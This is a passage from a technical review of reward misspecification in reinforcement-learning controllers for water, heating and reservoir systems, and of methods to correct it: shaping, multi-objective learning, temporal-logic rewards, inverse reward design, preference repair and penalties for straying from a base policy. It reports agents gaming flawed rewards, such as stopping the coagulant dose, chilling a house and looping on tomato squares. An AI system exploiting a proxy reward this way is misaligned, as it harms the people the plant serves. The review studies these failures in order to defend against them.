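Liu then learned from engineers and operators that the reward had left out free chlorine, the disinfectant remaining in the water, which regulators control strictly. Coagulant helps preserve free chlorine by removing organic matter that would otherwise react with it. The pilot had no sensor for free chlorine, so the experiment could not show whether a zero dose of coagulant reduced it. The thesis does not report any harm.

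The revised reward added the missing goal, using a reading of organic carbon as a substitute for free chlorine. This made the task much harder, because a change in dose took at least 30 minutes to affect the reading and about three hours to show its full effect. A new agent, which acted every three seconds, showed no improvement after ten hours of training.

The first experiment also had a software error, which sent the agent's commands to the setting for the maximum permitted dose instead of the setting for the dose itself. The agent could still control the dose indirectly by changing this limit, but a limit offers no protection if the controller can change it.

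In the second case, the month-long trial in the Indiana house, the learned controller adjusted the weights in its own objective as it ran. The weight on room temperature started close to zero, and the house became cold enough for an occupant to report discomfort on the second day. By then the controller had raised that weight sharply. This looks like a misweighted objective on a live system, though the controller's model of the house was also inaccurate and eventually implied that sunshine cooled the house.

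Occupants reported discomfort twice more in February, when both the thermostat and the room were at 18°C. They had said they wanted that temperature at those hours, so a constraint based on their stated preference would not have prevented the complaints.

The trial also shows how missing a comfort goal can inflate the measured energy saving. The learned controller used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary thermostat, but it kept the house at 18.3°C on average, compared with 19.9°C under the thermostat and a stated preference of 19.5°C. After Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for the cooler rooms, the saving was 8.0%.

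The lack of documented harm is weak evidence that live controllers are safe from reward hacking. The trials were short, the operators kept the controllers within narrow ranges, and companies have little reason to publish failures. As the chlorine example shows, a plant may not measure the goal that a policy neglects.

### Limits that nobody lists

Constraints do not solve the specification problem, because designers can omit a necessary limit just as they can omit a goal from the reward. The Drayton Valley agent could stop dosing because its permitted range went down to zero. A minimum dose would have prevented that, but someone would first have had to realise that the plant needed one.

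Missing limits are also harder to find than limits that are too tight. When limits were too tight in the cooling trials, the controller had no permitted action or could not copy a sensible decision by the existing rules, so engineers noticed and investigated. A missing limit produces no such error and may even make the savings look better. Engineers could also compare the two controllers to find missing limits, by looking for actions that the learned controller took and the existing rules never did. Some of those actions would be real improvements, such as the colder water from the cooling towers, so a person would have to judge each one.

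Optimisation also tends to push a system to its limits. When warmer water saved energy, the cooling controller aimed for the 45°F maximum. The tank's agent likewise drains the tank to 1 metre and keeps it there during normal operation, although an engineer who wrote "at least 1 metre" may have meant an emergency level. Designers therefore have to consider whether they would accept the plant running at each limit all day.

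Even so, constraints have advantages over a longer reward formula. Managers can state them in degrees or starts per day, and the controller cannot break one, even for a large energy saving. Engineers can also keep the same filter when they retrain the policy or enlarge its network, although a more capable agent may find harmful policies that the filter still allows.

Limits can even protect goals that nobody has stated, if they keep the controller close to established practice. Suppose operators have always filled and emptied the tank each day, and engineers require the level to pass both 2 and 4 metres every day. That rule would keep some fresh water moving through the tank, even if the engineers wrote it only to copy the old routine. But it would also block any better schedule that keeps the level steadier. Trane and the researchers faced the same choice when they relaxed limits to give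 the cooling controller more freedom. Each time a utility widens a range, it allows policies that its earlier tests never covered, so it needs to test the controller again.

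## Rewriting the reward by hand: shaping, several objectives and formal rules

A controller still looks for the highest reward within the limits a utility sets, so designers also try to improve the reward itself. They can add guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged, keep conflicting goals separate until people choose between them, or turn written operating rules into rewards. Language models can also draft reward formulas. The evidence for these methods comes from proofs, worked examples and simulations.

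### Guidance that cancels out

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to help an agent learn faster. The original tank reward gives little guidance. If the pump is off and the level is at 2 metres, the first penalty arrives five hours later. Adding a term for the distance from 3 metres provided feedback every hour, but it also made the return higher for twelve pump starts a day than for two. Grześ (2017) describes the general problem in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that earns a bonus in one part of the state space and loses no reward on leaving can increase its total reward by going back repeatedly.

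Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of guidance without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward at each step:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over three steps without discounting, the added terms are

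[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Grześ derives the same result for N steps with discounting:

shaped return = original return + γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Actions cannot affect the starting potential, so if the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from the same state. This does not change how the policies rank.

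For the tank, the designers could replace the hourly level term with a potential of −10 for each metre between the level and 3 metres. With no discounting, a controller that pumps for one hour and raises the level from 3 to 3.25 metres loses 2.5 in reward, then regains it in the idle hour that follows. A controller that pumps for six hours in a row loses 2.5 each hour and regains all of it as the level falls.

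| Day of pumping | Original return | With hourly level term | Shaped, final potential zero | Shaped, final potential kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two six-hour blocks | −240 | −420 | −240 | −240 |
| Twelve one-hour runs | −240 | −270 | −240 | −240 |
| First eight hours only, ending at 1 metre | −160 | −410 | −160 | −180 |

The preference for frequent switching disappears. Since the shaping terms cancel, the designers can also make the potential much steeper. At 80 a metre, an hour of pumping at a level of 2 metres scores 0 (−20 for energy and +20 for shaping), while an idle hour scores −20. This gives the agent an immediate reason to pump, although the policy that scores best over the whole day still drains the tank. An agent that trains only briefly might therefore keep more water than that policy would, and stop doing so after more training.

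Designers can easily leave the factor γ out of the shaping term. If they do so while discounting rewards, each step keeps an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ at 0.99, this is the old level term at a hundredth of its weight, so a slight pull towards frequent switching returns. Ng and colleagues proved that any change other than adding the full shaping term or rescaling the reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know more about the system.

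The potential assigned to the final state can also change which outcome the agent prefers. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. Entering one earns 100 and entering the other earns nothing, but their potentials are 10 and 1,000. The shaped rewards are then 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state that earns nothing whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. The same problem can arise when an episode stops after a fixed time, because it can end in many states. For the tank, these include every possible level at midnight.

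Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. Only dropping the last shaping reward is not enough, because on the draining day the level an hour before midnight is 1.25 metres, which would leave a penalty of 17.5.

In the tank example, keeping the final potential happens to discourage draining. It reduces the total reward for the draining day by 20, which is too little to offset the saving of 80. A potential steep enough to offset that saving would act as a terminal penalty, and the designers would do better to write it explicitly as one.

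Potential-based shaping prevents a term added to help learning from accidentally changing the goal. It preserves the optimum of the original reward, including that reward's faults. If the original reward scores two pump starts the same as twelve, or scores draining the tank highest, the shaped reward will still favour the same policies. A penalty for pump starts cannot take the potential-based form, because it is meant to change which policy is best.

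The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. In a review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that in current systems both the agent and the information used to guide it change during training.

### Keeping objectives separate

A shaped reward is still a single number, so someone has to decide before training how much of one goal is worth how much of another. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), that decision comes down to one weight, ω:

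r = −ω λ_E P − (1 − ω) λ_T Σ c(T)

Here P is the power used for heating and cooling, c(T) is the number of degrees by which a zone's temperature is outside 20–26°C, and the two λs are scaling constants. A reward with more goals needs more weights. Song, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-objective control of stormwater basins using deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to balance sediment, peak flow, abrupt changes in outflow and control effort. It outperformed two rule-based controllers and a static one, but a single agent of this kind gives a city only one way to balance those goals.

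Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each goal and produces a set of policies. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and people choose among them. If the tank's designers treated energy, distance from 3 metres and pump starts as separate goals, the set would exclude the day with twelve starts, because six two-hour runs need fewer starts and do as well on the other two goals. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) applies shaping to multi-objective rewards.

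Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2012), in *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems*, studied the Hoa Binh reservoir in northern Vietnam, which generates hydropower and protects Hanoi from floods. Each day, a learned policy chose how much water to release over the next 24 hours, given the date and the amount in storage. They trained policies on river flows from 1957 to 1978, using six weights, and simulated them on flows from 1995 to 2004. The table gives results for five of the six weights, along with the scores of the reservoir's actual operation in those later years.

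| Weight on hydropower | Hydropower score (higher is better) | Flood cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.110 |
| 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.124 |
| 0.9 | 0.335 | 0.184 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.203 |
| Historical operation | 0.292 | 0.129 |

With a weight of 0.7, the learned policy did slightly better than the historical operation on both goals. The operators may have had other goals that neither score measures, so this does not prove they ran the reservoir badly.

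The trade-offs, which a designer who trained one policy with one weight would not see, are more informative than that comparison. Raising the weight on hydropower from 0 to 0.1 yields 14% more power value for 4% more flood cost. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 yields 12% more power value but increases the flood cost by 48%. A policy that ignores floods yields only 1% more power value than the policy at 0.9 and adds another 10% to the flood cost.

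Each row of learned results required separate training. Castelletti and colleagues also proposed a method that adds the weight as an input to the value estimate, so one training process covers every weight. On the later flows, it scored better than separate training when flood control was weighted at least as heavily as power, though only slightly when the two were weighted equally. It did worse when power was weighted more heavily. With a weight of 0.7, it produced less power value and a higher flood cost than the separately trained policy at 0.1.

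The researchers attribute this to how far ahead hydropower must be planned. Water for the valuable production season from April to June must be stored about 200 days earlier, whereas emptying the reservoir before a flood takes about 10 days. The same team later reported, in *A multiobjective reinforcement learning approach to water resources systems operation* (2013), that the combined method was about as accurate as repeated training.

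### What a weighted sum can miss

All the Hoa Binh policies maximise a weighted sum, and some reasonable compromises are not the best choice under any weights. Suppose a reservoir has three possible release policies, which its managers score out of ten:

| Policy | Flood protection | River ecology | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir low | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
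| Seasonal compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follow the natural flow | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Whatever the weights, the seasonal compromise scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5. Yet if the managers need at least 3 on each goal, the compromise is their only acceptable policy. Raising the weight on flood protection past 0.5 only switches the highest-scoring policy from one extreme to the other.

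Castelletti and colleagues note that random mixtures of policies can fill such gaps. Here, tossing a coin each year to choose between the two extreme policies would average 5 on both goals. That average is better than the compromise's, but in every year either flood protection or ecology would score zero.

Weights are also hard to agree on when the goals belong to different countries. *MORL4Water* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) simulates monthly releases from four dams on the Nile over 20 years. The four objectives are Egypt's irrigation shortfall, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, Ethiopia's hydropower, and the number of months in which the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam stays high enough to generate power. Combining these into a single reward would require settling a dispute on which the three governments' negotiations remain deadlocked.

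A second simulation, of the Susquehanna River in the eastern United States, has six objectives: water supply to Baltimore, to Chester and to a nuclear plant, hydropower revenue, recreation, and shortfalls against the minimum flows that protect fish.

The researchers compared three learning algorithms with EMODPS, a specialist method for water systems that searches for policies with an evolutionary algorithm. They measured hypervolume, which indicates how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. On the Nile, the best learning algorithm, GPI-LS, reached 90% of EMODPS's hypervolume, up from 68% in the team's earlier benchmark, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025). On the Susquehanna, with two more objectives, GPI-LS reached only 18%, and the other two algorithms reached 3% or less.

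GPI-LS produced an average of 28 Nile policies per run, compared with 845 from the specialist method. Osika and colleagues suggest that a shorter list may be easier for decision-makers to use. But GPI-LS assumes that people's preferences follow a weighted sum of the objectives, so it is not designed to find compromises like the one in the table.

Even a score for a whole set of policies can be high when the policies neglect one goal. On the Susquehanna, an algorithm called CAPQL came within about 2% of the specialist method on expected utility, which averages performance over many possible weightings of the goals. But its hypervolume was only 3% of the specialist method's, because its policies did well on every goal except recreation.

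Keeping objectives separate mainly addresses misweighting, since people can see the trade-offs of each choice before they make it. It does not uncover a goal that nobody listed. *Multi-Objective Reservoir Management under Environmental Constraints* (Alfano, Zaniolo and colleagues, 2026) found that fully accounting for water temperature and the rapid flow changes caused by hydropower tangibly changed the best operating strategy for Alpine reservoirs. A Pareto set without those two goals would have offered managers a range of strategies, none of which took that damage into account.

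Separating the goals also does not improve how designers measure them. The heating and cooling study measures comfort by temperature alone because its testbed has no sensors for humidity or air movement. A separate comfort objective would still omit both.

### Rules about what happens over time

Some requirements concern a sequence of events. For example, an engineer might want the pump to stay off for at least two hours before each start. Checking that rule requires knowing when the pump last stopped, but the tank's reward is calculated only from the current level and the energy used in the past hour.

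Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. As *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it, a formula starts from conditions on measured quantities, such as "level at least 1 metre". It joins them with "not", "and" and "until", where "until" applies within a stated time interval. "Always" and "eventually" follow from these. If the controller records how many hours the pump has rested, the engineer can write the rule for one day as

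always, from hour 0 to hour 24: if the pump starts, then rest ≥ 2

Each formula also has a robustness value. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as roughly how far the measurements could move before whether the system obeys the rule would change. The value is positive when the system obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) uses this value directly as the reward.

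For the pump, the robustness is the shortest rest before any start, minus two hours. The table assumes that the pump repeats the same schedule every day.

| Day of pumping | Shortest rest | Robustness | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve one-hour runs | 1 hour | −1 | 3 m |
| Two six-hour blocks | 6 hours | 4 | 3 m |
| One twelve-hour run, starting at 8 a.m. | 12 hours | 10 | 1 m |

The rule correctly rejects the twelve short runs. But an agent rewarded with the full robustness value would choose the single long run, which lets the level fall to 1 metre every morning. The engineer asked for two hours of rest and did not need twelve hours. Counting only negative values would penalise violations without rewarding extra rest.

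Adding the rule "level always at least 1 metre" also helps. The robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the smaller of their separate values, which is 2 for the six-hour blocks and 0 for the single run. But this compares metres with hours, so the choice of units affects which policy scores highest, much as a weight would. The sign of the combined value still shows whether the pump obeys both rules.

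Taking the smallest value also makes learning harder, because an improvement at any time other than the worst moment of the day earns no reward. The 2017 study proves that a smoothed version of the robustness value gives similar guarantees, and reports that agents learned much faster with it.

A reward machine expresses the same rule by giving the reward a memory. It is a short list of stages, with a reward for each move between them. The agent observes the current stage together with the water level, so it can learn when a start is allowed. For hourly decisions and a penalty of 50, the pump needs three stages:

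| Current stage | If the pump is off for the next hour | If the pump is on for the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Move to "rested one hour" | Stay in "running" |
| Rested one hour | Move to "ready" | Move to "running", −50 |
| Ready | Stay in "ready" | Move to "running" |

If the designers add this machine to the reward that contains the hourly level term, the day with twelve short runs incurs twelve penalties and its return falls from −270 to −870. The day with two six-hour blocks stays at −420, so it now ranks higher. But the day with the highest return has six two-hour runs, which satisfy the rule and still return −270, so requiring a two-hour rest is the wrong rule if the engineer wanted two starts a day.

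A filter that blocks early starts would enforce this simple rule more reliably than a penalty. Reward machines are more useful when the agent has to learn to complete a sequence of stages. Current research combines reward machines with signal temporal logic, as in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026).

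Formal rules address scope errors in time, where a reward for a single step misses something visible only in a longer record. They also require engineers to state exactly what they mean. They do not correct omitted rules or badly chosen thresholds, and a faulty sensor can make a violation look like compliance. The pump calculations show which schedules such rewards favour, but a trained agent might not find them.

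### Rewards drafted by language models

A language model can draft a reward formula from a plain description of a plant and revise it using the training results. This could help with omitted goals, because a model trained on engineering texts may include pump wear or water age even when the description leaves them out. It is less likely to add an omitted goal that is specific to one site, such as keeping an unusually large reserve in a particular tank.

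The drafts can also introduce errors. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines LLM-generated rewards for non-infrastructure tasks where success is rare. The rewards can include penalties for lack of progress. These penalties need not take the potential-based form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The paper warns particularly about bonuses that repeat at every step, because they can favour longer episodes.

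Suppose, for example, that a language model proposes a bonus of 1 for every minute in which a storm basin's outflow stays within 0.10 cubic metres a second, and the episode ends when the basin is empty. A basin holding 1,800 cubic metres takes 300 minutes to drain at the limit, so the agent earns 300. At half that flow, draining takes 600 minutes and the agent earns 600. The agent would therefore learn to keep water in the basin as long as possible, which leaves less room for the next storm.

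A single bonus for emptying the basin would remove the gain from delay, but it could still change which policy earns the most reward. If the bonus were large and the episode had a time limit, the agent might exceed the flow limit to finish in time. Designers can find both problems before training by calculating the reward by hand for a slow, a steady and a hurried drain, as they would for a formula an engineer wrote.

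## Correcting a reward with human judgement or a trusted controller

Rewriting a reward by hand corrects only the faults that designers notice. Three other methods assume that the written reward is wrong and use other evidence of what people want. The first uses the situations the designers had in mind, the second uses people's comparisons of whole episodes, and the third uses the behaviour of a trusted controller. Researchers have tested all three in simulators, but not on a live plant. The simulators used for the second and third included one of highway traffic.

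### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what its designers want, not as a definition of it. Designers usually picture some typical situations and choose a reward that works well in them, so their choice reveals little about anything absent from those situations.

To put this into numbers, let w̃ be the weights in the written reward and w* the weights that would express what the designers want. An agent trained on w̃ in the designers' own situations produces certain average outcomes φ̃, such as hours of flooding. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to outcomes they value:

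P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

A larger β means that the designers are better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designers could have written.

In a hypothetical example, a storm basin drains through a valve into a river. The designers picture storms in which the river stays low, and they write a reward that subtracts 1 for each hour of street flooding. An agent trained on this reward opens the valve and prevents flooding. An agent trained on the only other reward they considered would have kept the valve closed and flooded the street for two hours. In the table, three versions of what the designers want start out equally likely, and β is 1.

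| What the designers may want | Chance of writing this reward | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per hour of flooding | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| −1 per hour of flooding, −3 per hour of release into a high river | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Flooding does not matter | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The written reward makes indifference to flooding less likely. It does not distinguish between the first two versions, because the designers never pictured a storm when the river was high.

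If a storm arrives when the river is already high, opening the valve at once prevents flooding but releases water into the high river for two hours. Waiting for the river to fall causes one hour of flooding. An agent that maximises the written reward opens the valve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent judge each plan by its worst score under the plausible rewards. The worst score is −6 for opening the valve and −1 for waiting, so this agent waits. If waiting meant seven hours of flooding, it would open the valve.

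The decision also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. In the scores above, it is a storm with no flooding and no release into a high river. If the engineer instead gives opening the valve a score of 0 under every reward, waiting scores −1, +5 and 0. The worst score for waiting is then below 0, so the agent opens the valve. In a preliminary test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting zero at the average outcomes in the designers' own situations, as in the first calculation.

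Their main experiments used a grid world in which a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designers' maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot received only raw sensor readings with no indicator for lava. The task became much harder when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. A drainage controller could have the same difficulty if it received only a label such as "large storm", which would hide the unusual river level.

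Caution can also prevent an agent from using improvements. If the city opened a relief tunnel, the agent might leave it unused and let a street flood, because some plausible rewards would penalise using the tunnel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the agent ask the designers about unfamiliar cases. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to make an agent cautious, including avoiding states where the plausible rewards differ widely.

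According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the inference assumes knowledge of the designers' training environment, the set of rewards they chose from and the behaviour that each would produce. The example above also worked only because the engineer had listed a reward that protects the river.

A more basic limitation for the tank is that the method relies on the reward being right in the situations it was written for. The controller drains the tank on an ordinary training day, so under this method the draining would be evidence that the designers do not mind a low tank. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the assumption of near-optimal behaviour in training does not hold in their own test cases, where the written reward fails from the beginning.

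### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and learn a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The method, preference-based reward repair, also needs a reference policy, such as an existing controller. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
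2. Record trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which trajectory is better in each pair, with one from each policy.
4. Fit a neural network for g to all the answers so far, then start the next round.

The fitting step assumes that people choose the trajectory with the higher return more often as the gap widens:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

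In the tank example, a day that drains the tank returns −160 and a day under the two-threshold rule returns −240, but the operators prefer the day under the rule. The correction has to reverse this gap of 80 by raising the return of the rule's day or lowering that of the draining day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the fitting that favour lowering the draining day's return. One discourages corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and the other discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory in a misranked pair.

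They reason that harmful proxies usually reward bad behaviour too much. Raising the reward for whatever the reference policy does would also teach the agent to copy that policy. Without the extra terms, the method was less stable and scored lower in all four simulators they used.

Comparing whole days does not show which hours made one day worse. The draining day fills the tank to 5 metres in the morning and leaves it at 1 metre by midnight, while the rule keeps the level between 2 and 4 metres. A correction that penalises full tanks would therefore fit the operators' answer as well as one that penalises nearly empty tanks. More comparisons could distinguish between these corrections, provided that the operators like some of the days with a full tank.

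The correction is also limited to the information in the state. If the tank's state includes the water level but not whether the pump is already running, a correction applied to single steps cannot identify a pump start, however many comparisons the operators make.

### How many comparisons it took

Three of the four test simulators are the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Pan and colleagues used. The fourth is a harder layout of the garden where dry tomatoes can look watered.

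| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Trajectories from each policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | 19 | 361 |
| Garden | Rewards tomatoes that only look watered | 19 | 361 |
| Glucose | Treatment cost in place of health | 39 | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | No political cost | 79 | 6,241 |

After two rounds, repair produced much better policies than learning a reward from scratch in every simulator except traffic, where the two did about equally well. By the end, repair matched or beat every alternative, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in all four simulators. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the experiments to get nine runs per method, repair had a statistically significant advantage over each alternative in at least one round in every simulator except traffic. The evidence that repair needs fewer comparisons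 is therefore weakest for traffic, the only one of the four simulators that models infrastructure.

The garden shows how learning a reward from scratch can go wrong. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was high whenever the agent stood on a square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one. The intended objective counts a tomato only on the first visit. In the comparisons, better trajectories included visits to more tomatoes, and the learned reward was based on the visits instead of the watering.

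Repairing the reward worked about as well with a random reference policy as with the usual one, so a utility's existing controller would not need to be excellent. The written reward matters more. When the method started from a random reward in the garden environment, it did not recover a near-optimal policy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers and comparisons that cover every trajectory the two policies can produce. The resulting policy may still not be the best one. If an old rule started the pump eight times a day and the new policy started it six times, operators would prefer the new one. Once the repaired reward also scored the new policy higher, the correction could stop at six starts a day even though two were possible.

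### Whether operators could give the answers

In these experiments, a program supplied all the answers using the intended objective, which a real utility cannot write down. But the method does suit plant staff such as the facility managers in the Trane cooling trials, who found it easier to judge situations than to list limits.

At a minute per comparison, a round as large as the traffic one, with 361 comparisons, would take operators six hours, and a round as large as the pandemic one would take more than 100 hours. But the 361 comparisons involve only 38 trajectories, so operators could do much less work by ranking 38 days of pumping once and having software derive every pairwise comparison from the ranking.

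Most of those pairs would compare days with different weather or demand, which makes it harder to judge the controller. Running both policies through the same 19 storms in a simulator would fix that, but would give only 19 pairs. To get more, a utility would need more storms or would have to ask operators to allow for the weather when they compare days.

An operator watching a replay of a day's valve movements can easily spot a chattering valve, but not stale water or pump wear. Unless the simulator calculates and displays those effects, operators comparing two days may consistently prefer the worse one, and more comparisons would reinforce the error.

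Inconsistent answers can also worsen results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise in the answers for the garden. A slight increase made no difference, but results worsened when they doubled the noise setting, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%.

Operators' preferences can also change with conditions. *Balancing Operators Risk Averseness in Model Predictive Control* (2024), a study of flood control at the Daecheong reservoir, found support for the assumption that operators reweigh their goals over time, so its controller adjusts its weights too. Comparisons collected on dry days might produce a reward correction that the same operators would reject during a flood.

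A more direct approach is to let operators intervene while the agent learns. *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT with Human Operators* (2020) proposes letting operators of water supply networks change the reward and remove actions from the agent's choices. Operators make fewer judgements this way than if they made hundreds of comparisons, but they have to recognise the danger themselves and decide how much to change the reward.

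### A bound based on a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the proxy as it is and limit how far the agent can move from a base policy, such as the utility's present controller. Their definition starts with the rewards at each state and action that the base policy visits. Let Z̃ be the proxy reward there, minus its average and divided by its standard deviation, and let Z be the same for the intended objective. The correlation is

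r = average of Z̃ × Z under the base policy

The definition requires r to be above zero. A proxy that meets this requirement can still be hacked, because optimisation can lead the agent into situations that the base policy rarely visits, as with the cars that stop on the ramp.

To measure that movement, let μ be the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the base policy is

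χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in intended objective ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are changes in the average reward per step, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The proof separates out the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the intended objective, Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy, this part has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Changing how often the agent visits each situation can raise the mean of this part by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come with a gain in the intended objective.

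Suppose the old tank controller keeps the level below 2 metres 10% of the time and a new one does so 20% of the time, with no other difference. Then χ² is 0.1²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, or 0.11. If r is 0.8, the bound guarantees an improvement only when the proxy rises by more than 0.2 standard deviations. If the new controller keeps the level below 2 metres half the time, χ² is 1.78 and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If the old controller never let the level fall below 2 metres, the bound does not cover a new controller that does.

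During training, the agent maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation r is weaker. The penalty may leave the agent no better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which another policy beats the base policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

### Why the comparison includes states

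A simpler penalty would compare only the actions that the two policies choose in the same state, as developers of language models commonly do. In a physical system, though, small differences in action can accumulate. If an old timetable runs the tank's pump for the same 12 hours every day and a new policy skips one of them, the two agree in 23 hours out of 24, but each skipped hour leaves the level another half a metre lower. After four days, the level is 2 metres below where the timetable would have kept it.

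In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range. They proved that no penalty in a broad class of penalties based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in every case.

They also prefer chi-squared to the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence because the chi-squared penalty grows much faster in situations the base policy rarely visits. The table gives their median scores on the intended objective with chi-squared penalties, where higher is better. The last row shows the share of the possible improvement over the base policy that the penalty on states and actions achieved.

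| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 | 5.9 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 | 2.4 |
| Proxy with penalty on actions | −1,290 | −12.3 | −74,800 | 6.2 |
| Proxy with penalty on states and actions | −1,150 | −11.2 | −47,600 | 9.2 |
| Trained on the intended objective | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 | 8.5 |
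| Share of possible improvement | 84% | 11% | 86% | Over 100% |

The penalty on states and actions prevented reward hacking in all four simulators. In traffic, penalising actions alone achieved most of the same benefit, so penalising states as well mattered less there than in the glucose simulator. The garden figure exceeds 100% because the agent trained on the intended objective did not find the best policy.

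In the pandemic case, the base policy imitated real governments' decisions, and a much better policy behaved very differently. Even the best version of the penalty for departing from the base policy therefore achieved only 21% of the possible improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues object to the whole approach on these grounds. They argue that when the base policy is poor, a strong penalty blocks improvement and a weak one permits reward hacking, so the reward itself has to change.

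These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that scored best on the intended objective. A utility could choose a penalty strength this way only if it already had a formula for its intended objective.

### A 2026 revision of the method

A controller with many sensors has too many possible states to count how often it visits each one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that their original software trained this network too little, so some policies still entered situations that the base policy never visited. Training it more thoroughly reduced those visits.

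The 2026 paper also changes what the agent optimises. Many possible rewards have the same correlation r with the proxy, and the agent trains against whichever of them gives its current policy the lowest score. This leads to a new bound:

gain in intended objective ≥ r × (gain in proxy) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

For the tank controller that spends 20% of its time below 2 metres, with r at 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.3, the old bound guarantees a gain of 0.125 standard deviations and the new one guarantees 0.15. Both bounds become positive at a proxy gain of 0.2, so the new one raises the guaranteed gain for policies that already had a guarantee but does not extend the guarantee to others.

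In simulation, the revised method had better worst-case scores than the original and similar scores on the intended objective. One version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known goals and reports which weights would hurt the policy most. Designers could use this to decide which part of a reward to check first. However, this version lost some of its advantage when the intended objective included goals missing from training, as with pump wear in the tank example.

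Neither method settles how to choose r. The 2026 study tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose, but it acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose r. To estimate r, a utility would need scores for the intended objective at individual moments of ordinary operation. Operators' scores for whole days would not be enough.

### What staying close could cost a pump station

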